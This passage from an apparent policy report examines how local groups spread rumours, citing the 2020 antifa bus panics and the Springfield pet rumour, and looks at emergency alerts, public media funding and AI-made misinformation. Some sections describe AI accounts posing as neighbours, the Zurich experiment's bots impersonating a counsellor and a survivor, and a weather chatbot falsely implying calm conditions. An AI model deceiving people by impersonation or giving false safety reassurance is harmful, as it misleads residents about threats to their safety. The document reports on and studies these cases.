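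Widespread job losses also remove some sources of outside help. When one plant closes, the state government can send the town money raised in places that are doing well. If office employment fell everywhere at once, state tax receipts would fall too, and every town would need help in the same year. Local papers that already lose money might not survive even a small drop in advertising.

Some towns depend on one large call centre or claims office and could still have a closure like Marienthal's. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites work by Manning and Aguirre (2026) on which places are most exposed to AI and which are likely to adapt if jobs are lost. A town with one dominant employer could find out now how much of its library's tax income, newspaper's advertising and union's dues depends on that employer, and how many of its club treasurers work there.

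## When local groups spread falsehoods or shut people out

Local clubs, churches and newspapers that survive a recession can still spread false stories or keep help from some residents. This is a more serious objection to relying on them than their lack of money, because it applies even when they are thriving. People pass on what frightens or interests them, and friends share false warnings as easily as true ones.

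Trust can make a local group's falsehoods more harmful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people believe 60% of what neighbours tell them and 20% of what strangers tell them. If they hear ten true claims and ten false ones, they will believe six of each from a neighbour but only two of each from a stranger. They are also less likely to ask a neighbour they trust whether he checked the claims.

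Two American rumours, from 2020 and 2024, spread through local groups in this way. Neither began with AI.

### Buses that never came

After a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd in May 2020, protests against racism spread across the United States, along with rumours that antifa, a loose collection of far-left activists who oppose fascism, was sending busloads of rioters to small towns. In *How False Antifa Protest Rumors Spread*, Alba and Decker (2020) counted at least 41 cities and towns where these rumours alarmed residents, and the rioters appeared in none of them.

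The first local post about an antifa protest in Great Falls, Montana, came from a businessman. He wrote in the Montana Liberty Coalition's Facebook group that "rumor has it" antifa would protest on Friday at five, and asked if anyone knew more or could protect businesses. Someone replied that the police had confirmed the rumour. The police had not, and later said they had been trying to quell it. BuzzFeed News traces most of Montana's antifa rumours to a state senator, Jennifer Fielder, who had warned her followers earlier that week about five vans of activists. On Friday, a handful of armed men stood at the edge of a protest by about 500 people.

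In Sioux Falls, South Dakota, the chamber of commerce, a respected organisation, spread the rumour. It tweeted that buses were on their way from Fargo and asked businesses to bring in any furniture that people could throw through windows. O'Donnell's *Analysis finds false antifa rumors spread in at least 41 cities* reports that the chamber had heard this from sources it considered credible. The chamber later deleted the tweet, but screenshots and related posts gathered more than 4,600 likes and shares on Facebook, according to the *New York Times*, quoted in Truth or Fiction (2020). Somebody also translated the message into Spanish.

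Officials sometimes made the rumour more believable by preparing for it. Iowa Public Radio's *Social Media Misinformation About 'Buses Of Rioters' Fuels Real Fears In Iowa* (2020) reports that the city of Muscatine told residents there was no credible threat, but added that police were "watching for protesters heading to Muscatine". Council Bluffs imposed a curfew and closed three interstate exits while civilians with rifles patrolled the courthouse. The head of the city's chamber of commerce later said he had found the threat credible because the police thought it worth preparing for. The mayor of Burlington responded better, driving with some others to the places where the buses were supposedly gathering. They found nothing, and he urged residents on Facebook not to add to the panic.

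The worst harm came in Washington State. A Twitter account posing as antifa threatened to "move into the residential areas". Twitter established that a white supremacist group, Identity Evropa, was running the account, but by then a gun shop in the town of Sequim had shared the threat on Facebook and called for people ready to defend homes and businesses. On 3 June the shop's owner, Seth Larson, arrived with armed men at a peaceful march of several hundred people, and families hurried home. VICE reports that when the organiser asked where he had got his information, he said "all over the internet", and that he apologised to her. According to People's World, Sequim's police chief told residents in a statement not to spread such rumours.

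The same day, a multiracial family of four on a camping trip stopped their converted white school bus in Forks, 73 miles to the west. People from seven or eight cars surrounded them in a car park and asked whether they were antifa. A city councillor who was there said he told everyone to leave them alone, but other residents posted photographs of the bus on community pages with the tag "#forksstrong". Cars followed the family to their campsite, and somebody felled trees across the road to trap them. VICE found no indication that Larson took part.

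Shannon Lowe, one of the four, said two young men with a chainsaw told her they had come to stop people who were trying to destroy their city. When the family explained that they were only camping, the men offered to cut them out. This short conversation corrected the men's mistake, which a day of posts among friends had not done.

The sheriff's detectives later interviewed ten people who had been at or near the scene. Peninsula Daily News' *Forks probe halted with no arrests* quotes the sheriff as saying the witnesses had "just clammed up". Loyalty among residents may have protected the people who acted on the rumour.

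These events took place before today's image generators existed, so AI images played no part in them. One widely shared picture showed white buses with "Soros Riot Dance squad" on their sides. AP's *False Claims Of Antifa Protesters Plague Small US Cities* (2020) reports that someone had made it by editing a photograph of a Michigan company's plain buses.

Matt Hildreth, who runs a progressive group that organises in rural areas, disagreed that local trust was the problem. He thought people were listening to strangers on Facebook who shared their politics and ignoring people they knew who did not. The threat to Sequim did come from a stranger, a fake antifa account, but it reached the town through a local shop, and O'Donnell writes that the rumours took off when trusted community sources pushed them. The count of 41 places leaves out towns where local ties stopped such rumours, so we can't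 use it to estimate how often they do.

### A lost cat in Springfield

Springfield, Ohio, had 58,000 residents in 2020 and gained 12,000 to 15,000 immigrants over the next four years, most of them Haitian. Its schools, housing and clinics were under strain. In late August 2024 a resident, Erika Lee, wrote in a local Facebook group that a neighbour's daughter's friend had lost her cat and found Haitians carving it up to eat. Dayton Daily News' *Woman who posted viral Springfield cat-eating claims* traces the rumour to this post.

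Lee had no first-hand knowledge of any such event. The neighbour said Lee had misstated her story and that the cat's owner was "an acquaintance of a friend", according to NBC Bay Area's *'It just exploded'*. So the story had passed through at least three people before it reached the group. If three people each repeat a story accurately four times out of five, it arrives intact only about half the time, even if the first person had it right.

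On 6 September an account on X called End Wokeness posted a screenshot, which had 4.9 million views a week later. JD Vance, then an Ohio senator running for vice-president, also spread the claim, and Donald Trump repeated it in a televised debate on 10 September. A few hours before the debate, Springfield's mayor, Rob Rue, had said there were no credible reports of immigrants harming pets. The police said the same, and the debate's moderator corrected Trump on air. Ramirez Uribe (2024) reports that Vance persisted after local leaders corrected him, while conceding that the rumours might turn out to be false. Lee deleted her post and said she regretted it.

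On 12 September a bomb threat closed Springfield's city hall, and the next day threats led the school district to evacuate two elementary schools and close a middle school. Vilbrun Dorsainvil, who was a doctor in Haiti and now works as a nurse assistant in Springfield, said he feared a mass shooting. Attendance at an English class for Haitians had fallen by about half even before the debate, because people did not feel safe leaving home.

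AI images appeared only after the claim had gone viral. On 9 September, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee posted an AI-made picture of Trump holding a duck and a kitten, and similar pictures followed. They repeated the claim as jokes, and nobody had to think they were real. For evidence, people used real material from elsewhere: a photograph of a man carrying a dead goose in Columbus, and a video about a woman accused of killing a cat in Canton. The woman had no connection with Haitians.

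Springfield's local institutions behaved differently from those in Sioux Falls and Muscatine. The mayor and police clearly denied the story before most of the country had heard it, but their denials did little to protect the city once national politicians found the story useful.

### Clubs and the Nazi Party

The bus rumours lasted a few weeks, but evidence from interwar Germany suggests that an active local civic life can also help a dangerous movement grow over many years.

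Sociologists once thought that dictators mainly recruited people who had lost their social ties. In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) tested this by asking whether the Nazi Party grew faster in towns with more clubs. They found 1920s directories for 229 towns and cities, which listed 22,127 associations, not counting political and religious ones. Nearly half were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs and animal breeders' societies. They compared the directories with a sample of the party's membership cards covering 9,169 people who joined in those towns between 1925 and January 1933.

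In towns with more clubs per resident than the median, about 35 people in every 1,000 joined the Nazi Party, compared with 28 in the other towns, a difference of 27%. Catholics and manual workers were less inclined to join, so Satyanath and colleagues adjusted for their numbers and for the size of the town. The link remained, and people joined at least 15% faster in towns with one standard deviation more clubs. Chess and hiking clubs predicted faster entry, as did military clubs.

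Nazi Party members recruited through these clubs. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904. After he joined the party in 1929, he used his position in the clubs to win it many new members. Another man had rightly considered the Nazis a group of criminals, but he set that judgement aside when he learned that a calm, quiet colleague he respected and trusted was one of their local leaders.

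Some other feature of these towns could have led to both the clubs and the support for the Nazis. Satyanath and colleagues reply that many differences in club life dated from the revolution of 1848, when democrats demanded the right to assemble. Towns that sent delegates to the revolution's democratic congresses still had more clubs in the 1920s, and a democratic past seems unlikely to have attracted people to Hitler. But when the researchers compared towns only with others in the same German state, the estimated effect of clubs on Nazi Party entry fell by about half. The study also counts clubs rather than their members, and it doesn't measure whether people who joined the party believed any particular falsehood.

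The political scientist Sheri Berman offered an explanation in 1997. National parties and governments served many Germans badly, so these people put their energy into clubs instead. They gained organising skills and contacts there, but the clubs mostly brought together people from the same social groups and did little to connect them with democratic politics. The Nazis then recruited these experienced activists and used their networks to reach other people. On Berman's account, the same clubs would have done much less harm if people had thought the parties worth joining.

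Differences between the German states fit Berman's explanation. Outside Prussia, the largest state, clubs strongly predicted Nazi entry in states with unstable governments but did not predict it in states with stable ones. In Prussia, which had a stable democratic government for most of the period, the link was weak and could be due to chance. The comparison outside Prussia covers only 58 towns in unstable states and 48 in stable ones, and the states also differed in other ways. Besides being stable, Prussia's government cracked down on paramilitary groups, banned political uniforms and for long periods stopped Hitler from speaking there.

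### Who gets the aid

Local groups can harm outsiders without spreading falsehoods, simply by looking after their own members. Daniel Aldrich's *The Externalities of Strong Social Capital* (2011) examines villages in Tamil Nadu, India, after the December 2004 tsunami. Many fishing villages there had councils with long experience of settling disputes and dealing with outsiders. Aldrich found that these councils sped up their members' recovery by helping them act together and putting them in touch with aid organisations.

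The same councils made recovery harder for people outside them, including women, migrants, Muslims and Dalits (the people at the bottom of the Hindu caste system). Relief agencies found it convenient to work through a council that knew the village, but families that the council did not count as part of the community could miss out on relief. The members' bonding ties to one another and linking ties to the agencies helped them but disadvantaged everyone else.

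Research that measures average recovery can easily miss the people a local group shuts out. Suppose that in one village, 80 families on the council's list get back to work in 10 weeks, while 20 families who are not on it take 40 weeks. In a second village, which has no council, every family takes 20 weeks. The first village appears to have recovered faster because its average is 16 weeks, but a fifth of its families waited twice as long as anyone in the second.

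Information can spread through the same local networks as aid. If a town sends flood warnings through a church mailing list and a residents' association, the warnings may reach most homeowners within minutes but miss the migrant workers who rent rooms by the river.

### Accounts posing as neighbours

In Great Falls, one false comment turned a question into a confirmed report. With AI, one person could post dozens of such comments from accounts that had posed as neighbours for months. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of swarms, groups of AI-run accounts that work together and adapt to the people they interact with.

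Some of the necessary abilities already exist. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which language models cheaply wrote falsehoods that readers rated as more human-like than text written by people. They also cite research in which propagandists used such tools to publish more without losing credibility. For four months from late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted about 1,700 comments, in some of which they posed as a trauma counsellor or a rape survivor. The researchers reported that no user said they suspected AI had written the comments.

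That experiment took place on a large forum of anonymous strangers, and the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. It doesn't show that a swarm could run itself or fool neighbours who know one another. Both possibilities are forecasts, as is the wider claim that swarms threaten democracy, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the final effect "is not predetermined". The warning also applies outside the rich countries that have supplied most of the evidence so far. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) discusses the risks for democracy and development in Africa.

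People have also infiltrated communities without AI. According to Iowa Public Radio, Russian operators created hundreds of fake American accounts and groups before the 2016 election and staged in-person rallies. That took a large staff, so it was an unlikely way to influence a town of 8,000. AI mainly reduces the work needed to go after a small target, as it did with the fake recording of a suburban principal.

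Over six months, ten AI accounts could join a town's Facebook group of 3,000 members, praise the bakery and sympathise about lost dogs. One of them could then ask whether anybody else has heard that the tap water is unsafe, and four others could say that their children are ill. A resident who would doubt a single stranger may believe five apparent neighbours, although one person controls them all. This would be much harder in a group of 60 people who meet every month, because a member could ask which of the five has ever come to a meeting.

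### Ties between the right people

Evidence from Germany and Sioux Falls casts doubt on the argument, made by defenders of local institutions, that bonding ties cause most of these problems and bridging ties can limit them. Satyanath and colleagues sorted German clubs into those that reinforced social divisions and those that brought different people together, and both kinds predicted entry into the Nazi Party. The Spanish translation in Sioux Falls also suggests that ties between two groups can spread a rumour from one to the other.

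It probably matters which groups the ties connect. A German chess club might bridge classes by bringing together a lawyer and a baker, but Jews made up only about 0.8% of the population in the towns studied. A club of fifty would have averaged less than one Jewish member, even if it welcomed everyone equally. Most of these clubs could not have introduced their members to many of the people the Nazis attacked.

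The evidence is better for ties between the groups in conflict. In *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life* (2002), Ashutosh Varshney compared Indian cities that had repeated riots between Hindus and Muslims with similar cities that stayed mostly calm. The calm cities had more business associations, unions and other organisations with both Hindu and Muslim members. When tension rose, these members could quash rumours and pass information to the police. Violence also destroys such organisations, so the calm cities may have had more of them partly because they were calm. The study is still the most relevant here because it covers places where false stories could start a riot.

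In Springfield, a woman who worked with many Haitians replied to Facebook posts that the story was untrue. Another resident told Ramirez Uribe that the rumours were "probably" true, though he had no first-hand knowledge, and said of the Haitians, "I just don't trust them." The woman could draw on what she knew about the people accused. But two cases are too few to show that contact made the difference, and people who already like newcomers may be more willing to work with them.

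### Corrections and outside checks

A local group could also adopt rules about what its members post. If Springfield's Facebook group had required anyone making an accusation to say who had seen it happen, Lee would have had to go back to her neighbour, who might have corrected her. Another rule could require members to correct a false post where it first appeared instead of just deleting it. The Sioux Falls chamber and Lee both deleted their posts, but the screenshots kept circulating without a correction.

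There is little evidence that such rules work. In Payette County, Idaho, residents began calling the sheriff's office after a Facebook user said that the sheriff had seen antifa rioters. AP reports that the calls did not taper off until the office denied the claim on Facebook. The denial may have worked because the sheriff knew what he had seen, whereas Springfield's mayor could say only that nobody had produced evidence. But the calls might have stopped anyway. Researchers could learn more by asking the moderators of fifty town groups to require a first-hand source for alarming claims. Half of the groups, chosen at random, would start six months before the rest, and researchers would compare how far false reports spread in each half during that time.

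Outside sources can catch mistakes by a town's own leaders. When the sheriff of Humboldt County, California, said that the state's highway patrol had confirmed buses of antifa activists, the patrol denied it, and he withdrew part of his claim. Residents of Sequim needed Twitter's records to discover who was behind the fake antifa account. Using sources that are independent of one another also protects people when a single trusted hub is wrong or when several newsrooms print the same AI-made mistake. In both American rumours, though, outside checkers were much better at establishing the truth than at persuading people of it. PEN America says that many people from marginalised groups have had mixed experiences with otherwise reliable news organisations, so the people a rumour harms may have their own reasons to doubt an outside newspaper.

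The German evidence supports outside authority more than outside information, since Prussia used police powers as well as argument. That precedent is uncomfortable because a government could also use the power to ban a dangerous movement's meetings against a union. For disaster aid, a milder check would be enough. A relief agency could compare the village council's list with its own door-to-door count, then visit any families missing from the council's list.

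## Links to alert systems, platforms and public funding

A library or newspaper can't set off an alarm on every phone near a river or see who controls a group of fake accounts, and a small radio station may not be able to afford a new transmitter. Towns depend on governments, technology companies and donors for these things, but most of these organisations have nobody in the town to check whether the river has flooded.

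### How an American alert travels

Suppose a US county emergency manager decides to evacuate everyone along a river. She writes a message, marks the area on a map and sends both to IPAWS, the national alert system run by FEMA, the federal disaster agency. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates phone networks and broadcasters, and its *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026) describes what happens next.

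If she chooses to alert phones, the mobile networks collect the message from IPAWS and broadcast it from their masts, so nobody needs a list of phone numbers. The message can be up to 360 characters. Networks must cover the whole area she marked and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile, with exceptions for older phones and those with location services turned off. Not all networks repeat the message, so someone who drives into the area later may miss it.

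Radio and television stations can get the alert from IPAWS over the internet or by monitoring other stations' broadcasts. A broadcast alert begins with tones that encode the type of emergency, the county and the time the alert expires. When a station's equipment detects tones for its own county, it rebroadcasts the alert, which other stations then pick up. This relay between stations is the older method, and it still works when the internet is down.

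Public radio stations are often important links in that chain. A California State Assembly paper gives the example of KCBX in San Luis Obispo, which backs up the area's main relay station because it has a long range and usually stays on air in bad weather.

Not every county can send its own alerts. North Carolina Emergency Management's *Next Generation Warning System Grant Program* describes a continuing effort to get all 100 of the state's counties authorised to do so. An alert is also only a short instruction. People checking a warning usually want to know which road out of town is open, and they still have to ask somebody.

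### Forged and mistaken alerts

In 2025 hackers took over badly secured equipment at several American radio stations and broadcast alert tones along with a song containing racial slurs. The FCC reports that successful attacks continued into 2026. In June 2026 it ordered stations to replace default passwords, install security updates promptly and limit remote access to their equipment. It had recommended similar steps several times since 2020, but some stations had not taken them.

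The FCC has also proposed that equipment authenticate every alert before transmitting it. Its *Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2026) invited comments on this and other changes until 31 August 2026, and replies until 29 September. Authentication would stop a forger from setting off alerts by playing convincing tones into the system, but it would not stop a mistake by an authorised sender. In January 2018 a Hawaii state employee mistakenly warned the whole population of an incoming ballistic missile, and phones did not receive a correction for 38 minutes.

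### Rural radio after the cuts

A landslide in 2023 cut off electricity, phones, television and internet for part of Wrangell, an island town in Alaska. The manager of KSTK, the only local broadcaster, said radio was the one source of information left (MPR News, *Public media stations in rural America say emergency-alert funding is in jeopardy*, 2025).

Congress withdrew $1.1 billion from public media in July 2025 (WHYY, *After Trump and Congress spending cuts, public media stations wait on money*). The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), which had passed federal money to stations since the 1960s, then closed. *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (Folkenflik, 2026) reports that the federal money made up 8% to 10% of the average public radio station's budget. Rural stations relied on it far more. KSTK lost over half its income, and KQ2 reports that KRZA, which has two employees and is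 the only public radio station in Colorado's San Luis Valley, lost about half its budget.

Listeners have replaced some of the money. WNIN, in Evansville, Indiana, lost roughly half its budget when state and federal funding both ended, and laid off a fifth of its staff. Its members then gave just over $1 million, about 40% more than usual, and it expected to finish the year with a surplus. KSUT, in rural Colorado, made no cuts. But *A Year After Defunding* (Beroza, 2026) reports that one station closed in December 2025 and that at least one rural region lost its broadcast signal, though the station there continues online. Beroza writes for a group that campaigns to restore the funding, and Folkenflik works for NPR, which the same law affected. Both cite a tally by the news site Semipublic, which had counted between 500 and 600 lost jobs by the summer of 2026.

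The cuts also interrupted repairs to alert equipment. Congress had set aside $136 million between 2022 and 2024 for equipment such as generators and transmitters, and CPB was distributing the money. Payments stalled during a dispute between CPB and FEMA, and at least $96 million remained undistributed when CPB began to close. Nine stations told NPR in August 2025 that they were still waiting to be repaid for money they had spent, and another ten had not risked starting work.

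FEMA has continued the programme, but only states and Native American tribes can now apply. *Fiscal Year 2026 Next Generation Warning System Grant Program* (2026) offers $48 million, and FEMA expects to make five to ten awards. States can pass money on if FEMA approves, so a station like KRZA can get this money only if its state wins an award and then chooses the station over sirens, digital billboards and other permitted projects.

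Replacing a broken alert box has become harder too. Stations must use dedicated, FCC-certified equipment. NewscastStudio's *Broadcast industry split on Emergency Alert System modernization plan* reports that Sage, which supplies about 90% of radio stations, has stopped making its boxes because it can't get the old components. Only one maker remains, according to a broadcaster quoted in Radio World's *Sage Alerting Systems Looks to the Future of EAS*. The FCC has proposed letting stations use software instead. That should make updates easier, but a station with two employees would still need someone to install and secure the software.

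### Alerts written by AI

In October 2026, as Hurricane Isaias approached the Gulf Coast, the emergency manager of Mobile County, Alabama, advised people to get updates from a trusted source such as the National Weather Service. Duggins (2026) reported the advice for the state's public radio network in *Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media for updates*. But another local emergency manager published an incorrect graphic, made with a chatbot, of where the storm's strongest winds might hit the Alabama coast.

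Most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, according to *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026), an article for the climate news site Grist. But Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, and most other experts think its use is already widespread in state and local offices. Bittle explains that chatbots are attractive because they can help emergency managers, who tend to write in jargon and leave out things they assume people know.

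Texas Connect (2025), a University of Texas publication, reports research in which people often found AI-written emergency messages more credible than those written by humans. This is good news only if the messages are accurate, since the faulty graphic probably looked credible too. *To Run or Not to Run* describes an experiment in which 420 participants see a hurricane evacuation post from either a human or an AI system, with or without an error. The results should show whether people forgive humans or AI systems more readily for mistakes.

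Residents can also ask a chatbot about the weather. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude on 69 cases built from real American weather alerts. When the assistant couldn't see the alerts, 38% of its answers implied that conditions were calm. Telling it to disclose that it couldn't see them did not help. The figure was then 45%, and the difference could easily be chance. The assistant never gave false reassurance when it could see the alerts.

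The assistant then tended to make the opposite mistake. With a simple prompt, it raised some alarm in 28 of 32 cases where there was no alert. At that rate, someone who asked every morning would get about 310 false alarms in a year with ten days of real warnings. A more carefully written prompt eliminated the false alarms in the tests. One person labelled all the answers, and the tests covered one system, so the rates may not apply to other chatbots. But a county or library that offers residents an assistant would be wise to give it the official alert feed and test it on days with and without alerts.

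### Labels and moderation

A provenance label records where a picture, video or recording came from. The main standard, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record to a file. The record can show which camera or AI tool produced the file and how people edited it. Some AI companies also hide a watermark in the picture itself, which is harder to remove than the attached record.

An intact record of a photo's origin could let a local reporter determine within a minute whether a picture of a flooded street is from today or from ten years ago. Google's Pixel 10 phones add such a record to every photo, so a resident who photographs a bridge that is still standing can also offer some evidence that the picture came from a camera.

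Most of what reaches a reporter won't have a record of where it came from. Taking a screenshot removes the record, forgers can choose tools that don't add one, and platforms often strip it out or don't show it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a labelled AI video to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign of its origin. The European Union's AI Act set an August 2026 deadline for AI companies to start marking their output, although the European Commission later proposed giving existing systems more time. California chose the same month for large AI companies, and January 2027 for large platforms to start showing the records to users.

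Platform moderators have information that nobody in a town can get. They can see when one person controls five accounts that seem to belong to neighbours, or who runs an account like the one that alarmed Sequim, and they can block thousands of copies of a post at once. But moderation is often slow, and the companies have reduced it. When a tsunami alert went out around the Pacific in July 2025, AI-made videos of giant waves got millions of views before moderators or fact-checkers could respond (Beaty, 2025, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*). Earlier that year, Meta had replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users. These notes appear only once users who normally disagree rate them as helpful, and few users will know enough to judge a note about a local matter, such as whether a particular bridge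 in Lancaster is standing.

There is a good case for improving platform labels and moderation before spending money on local institutions. One change at a large platform protects people day and night in every county, including the 238 American counties with no newsroom. It would also be the cheapest way to deal with the fake storm alerts that differ only in the name of the state.

Labelling would help less in the bridge example. When fakes were easy to make, a picture of the wreckage raised the chance of a collapse from 0.01% to 0.9%. Suppose that labels now identify 80% of fakes and are never applied to real photographs. If the picture has a label, it is no longer evidence of a collapse, and the chance returns to about 0.01%. If it has no label, the chance rises to 4.3%, because most fakes would have had one, and the railway still has to send someone to look. Even a labelled fake doesn't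 prove that the bridge is sound, since people also make AI pictures of real disasters.

Platforms would benefit from hearing quickly from people who have checked a claim in person. The EU requires platforms to prioritise reports from approved "trusted flaggers", but only reports of illegal content, and a fake picture of a bridge may be legal. A newsroom or county emergency office could have a similar fast channel for flagging false claims about public safety in its area. The channel would need an appeals process, because a local official could use it to bury a true but embarrassing report.

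### Finland and Ukraine

Some governments give local bodies a defined role in national emergencies. Under Finland's approach, called comprehensive security, ministries, municipalities, companies and voluntary organisations agree on their tasks beforehand and practise them together. Municipalities must by law plan how they will keep services running. The Finnish Red Cross coordinates the Voluntary Rescue Service, a network of about fifty organisations that supplies volunteers when the police need help searching for a missing person. Media companies belong to a "media pool" that prepares to keep news available in a crisis.

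The Finnish arrangement avoids a problem with Occupy Sandy, which nobody could hold to a promise. It is much harder to tell how well the arrangement protects Finns from fakes. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 67% of Finns said they trusted most news most of the time, the highest share among 48 countries and regions. But Finland also has good schools, a strong public broadcaster and a long history of high trust, and the survey can't separate their effects from those of emergency planning.

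Ukraine has relied more on places that people already used. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the government had begun using libraries to teach people to use online public services. Since then, libraries have also taken in displaced people, and some have served as "points of invincibility", where residents can get warm, charge phones and go online during power cuts. Russian attacks have damaged or destroyed hundreds of libraries, so even a well-used network needs backup sites.

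The best measurement from Ukraine is of Learn to Discern, a media literacy course that IREX, an American non-profit, ran for about 15,000 people in 2015 and 2016. A year and a half later, IREX's researchers found that participants were 13% more likely than similar people who had not taken the course to correctly identify and analyse a false news story. IREX did not assign people to the course at random, so participants may have been more motivated to begin with. The study also did not test whether it mattered where they learned.

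An American county could adopt Finland's practice of agreeing on tasks in advance for little more than the cost of some meetings. Using libraries as Ukraine does would cost more, because each branch would need back-up power and staff.

### Paying without control

A government that pays for local news can influence it without censoring anything. To keep its state funding when federal money ended, South Dakota Public Broadcasting promised to continue full coverage of the state legislature and of high-school sports and arts competitions. It then laid off seven of its 11 journalists. Folkenflik reports that angry donors gave a record $8 million, which allowed the broadcaster to rehire one of the seven, Lori Walsh.

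New Jersey funds local news and information projects through an independent charity, the New Jersey Civic Information Consortium, to limit politicians' influence. A 2018 law created the consortium and protects recipients' editorial independence. Several public universities help to run it, and politicians appoint only a minority of its board, but the legislature still decides its funding each year. Supporters had hoped for $5 million at the start, but the first payment, in 2020, was $500,000. Funding later rose to about $3 million a year. The consortium has funded dozens of projects, but no controlled study appears to have tested whether residents became better informed.

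Governments can also reserve part of the advertising they already buy for local outlets. In 2019 New York City told its agencies to spend at least half of their print and digital advertising budgets on community and ethnic media, which brought these outlets about $10 million in the first year. Rebuild Local News reports that Maryland has passed the first statewide rule of this kind and that Vermont's governor has ordered agencies to favour local news. The money pays for notices the government needs anyway, such as those about vaccinations. But officials who choose where to advertise can punish a paper for its reporting. In 2022 Delaware County, New York, moved its public notices out of a local paper after supervisors complained about its coverage of county business. A rule that divides the money by audience size, as measured by an outside body, would make this harder.

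Tax credits give officials the least choice over who gets funded, because any newsroom that meets the conditions can claim them. New York State set aside $30 million a year for three years and pays half of a journalist's wages, up to $25,000. Illinois offers $5 million a year. The weekly in the earlier example lost almost $48,000 in a recession, and New York's credit for one well-paid reporter could cover about half of that. But much of the money may go to jobs that would have existed anyway. New York's $30 million could support 1,200 jobs at the full rate. If 1,000 of those would have survived without the credit, the state would be paying $150,000 for each job it saved. Credits also don't help counties that have no newsroom.

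Donors can start a local news outlet. The Banner, whose reporter called the principal's union in the Pikesville case, began with a $50 million pledge from the hotel businessman Stewart Bainum and now has 82,000 paying subscribers. In public radio, a group of foundations has financed the Public Media Bridge Fund, which helped WNIN and KSUT. *Florida's Public Radio Emergency Network Goes Regional With $1.2 Million Grant* (Langan, 2026) reports that the fund is also helping Florida's stations extend their shared emergency service to other states.

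Donations are small compared with the need. Press Forward, the largest recent effort by American foundations, began in 2023 with $500 million over five years. If all of it went to reporters who cost $60,000 a year each, it would pay for about 1,700 of the 25,000 that Waldman thinks the country lacks. Donors also have their own interests, and they can stop giving. The president of KCRW in Los Angeles told Folkenflik that, after last year's surge in giving, "Things are starting to float back down to where they were before." A station can better withstand losing a donor or angering a legislature if neither supplies most of its budget, but that is hardest to arrange in places like Wrangell, which have few potential donors.
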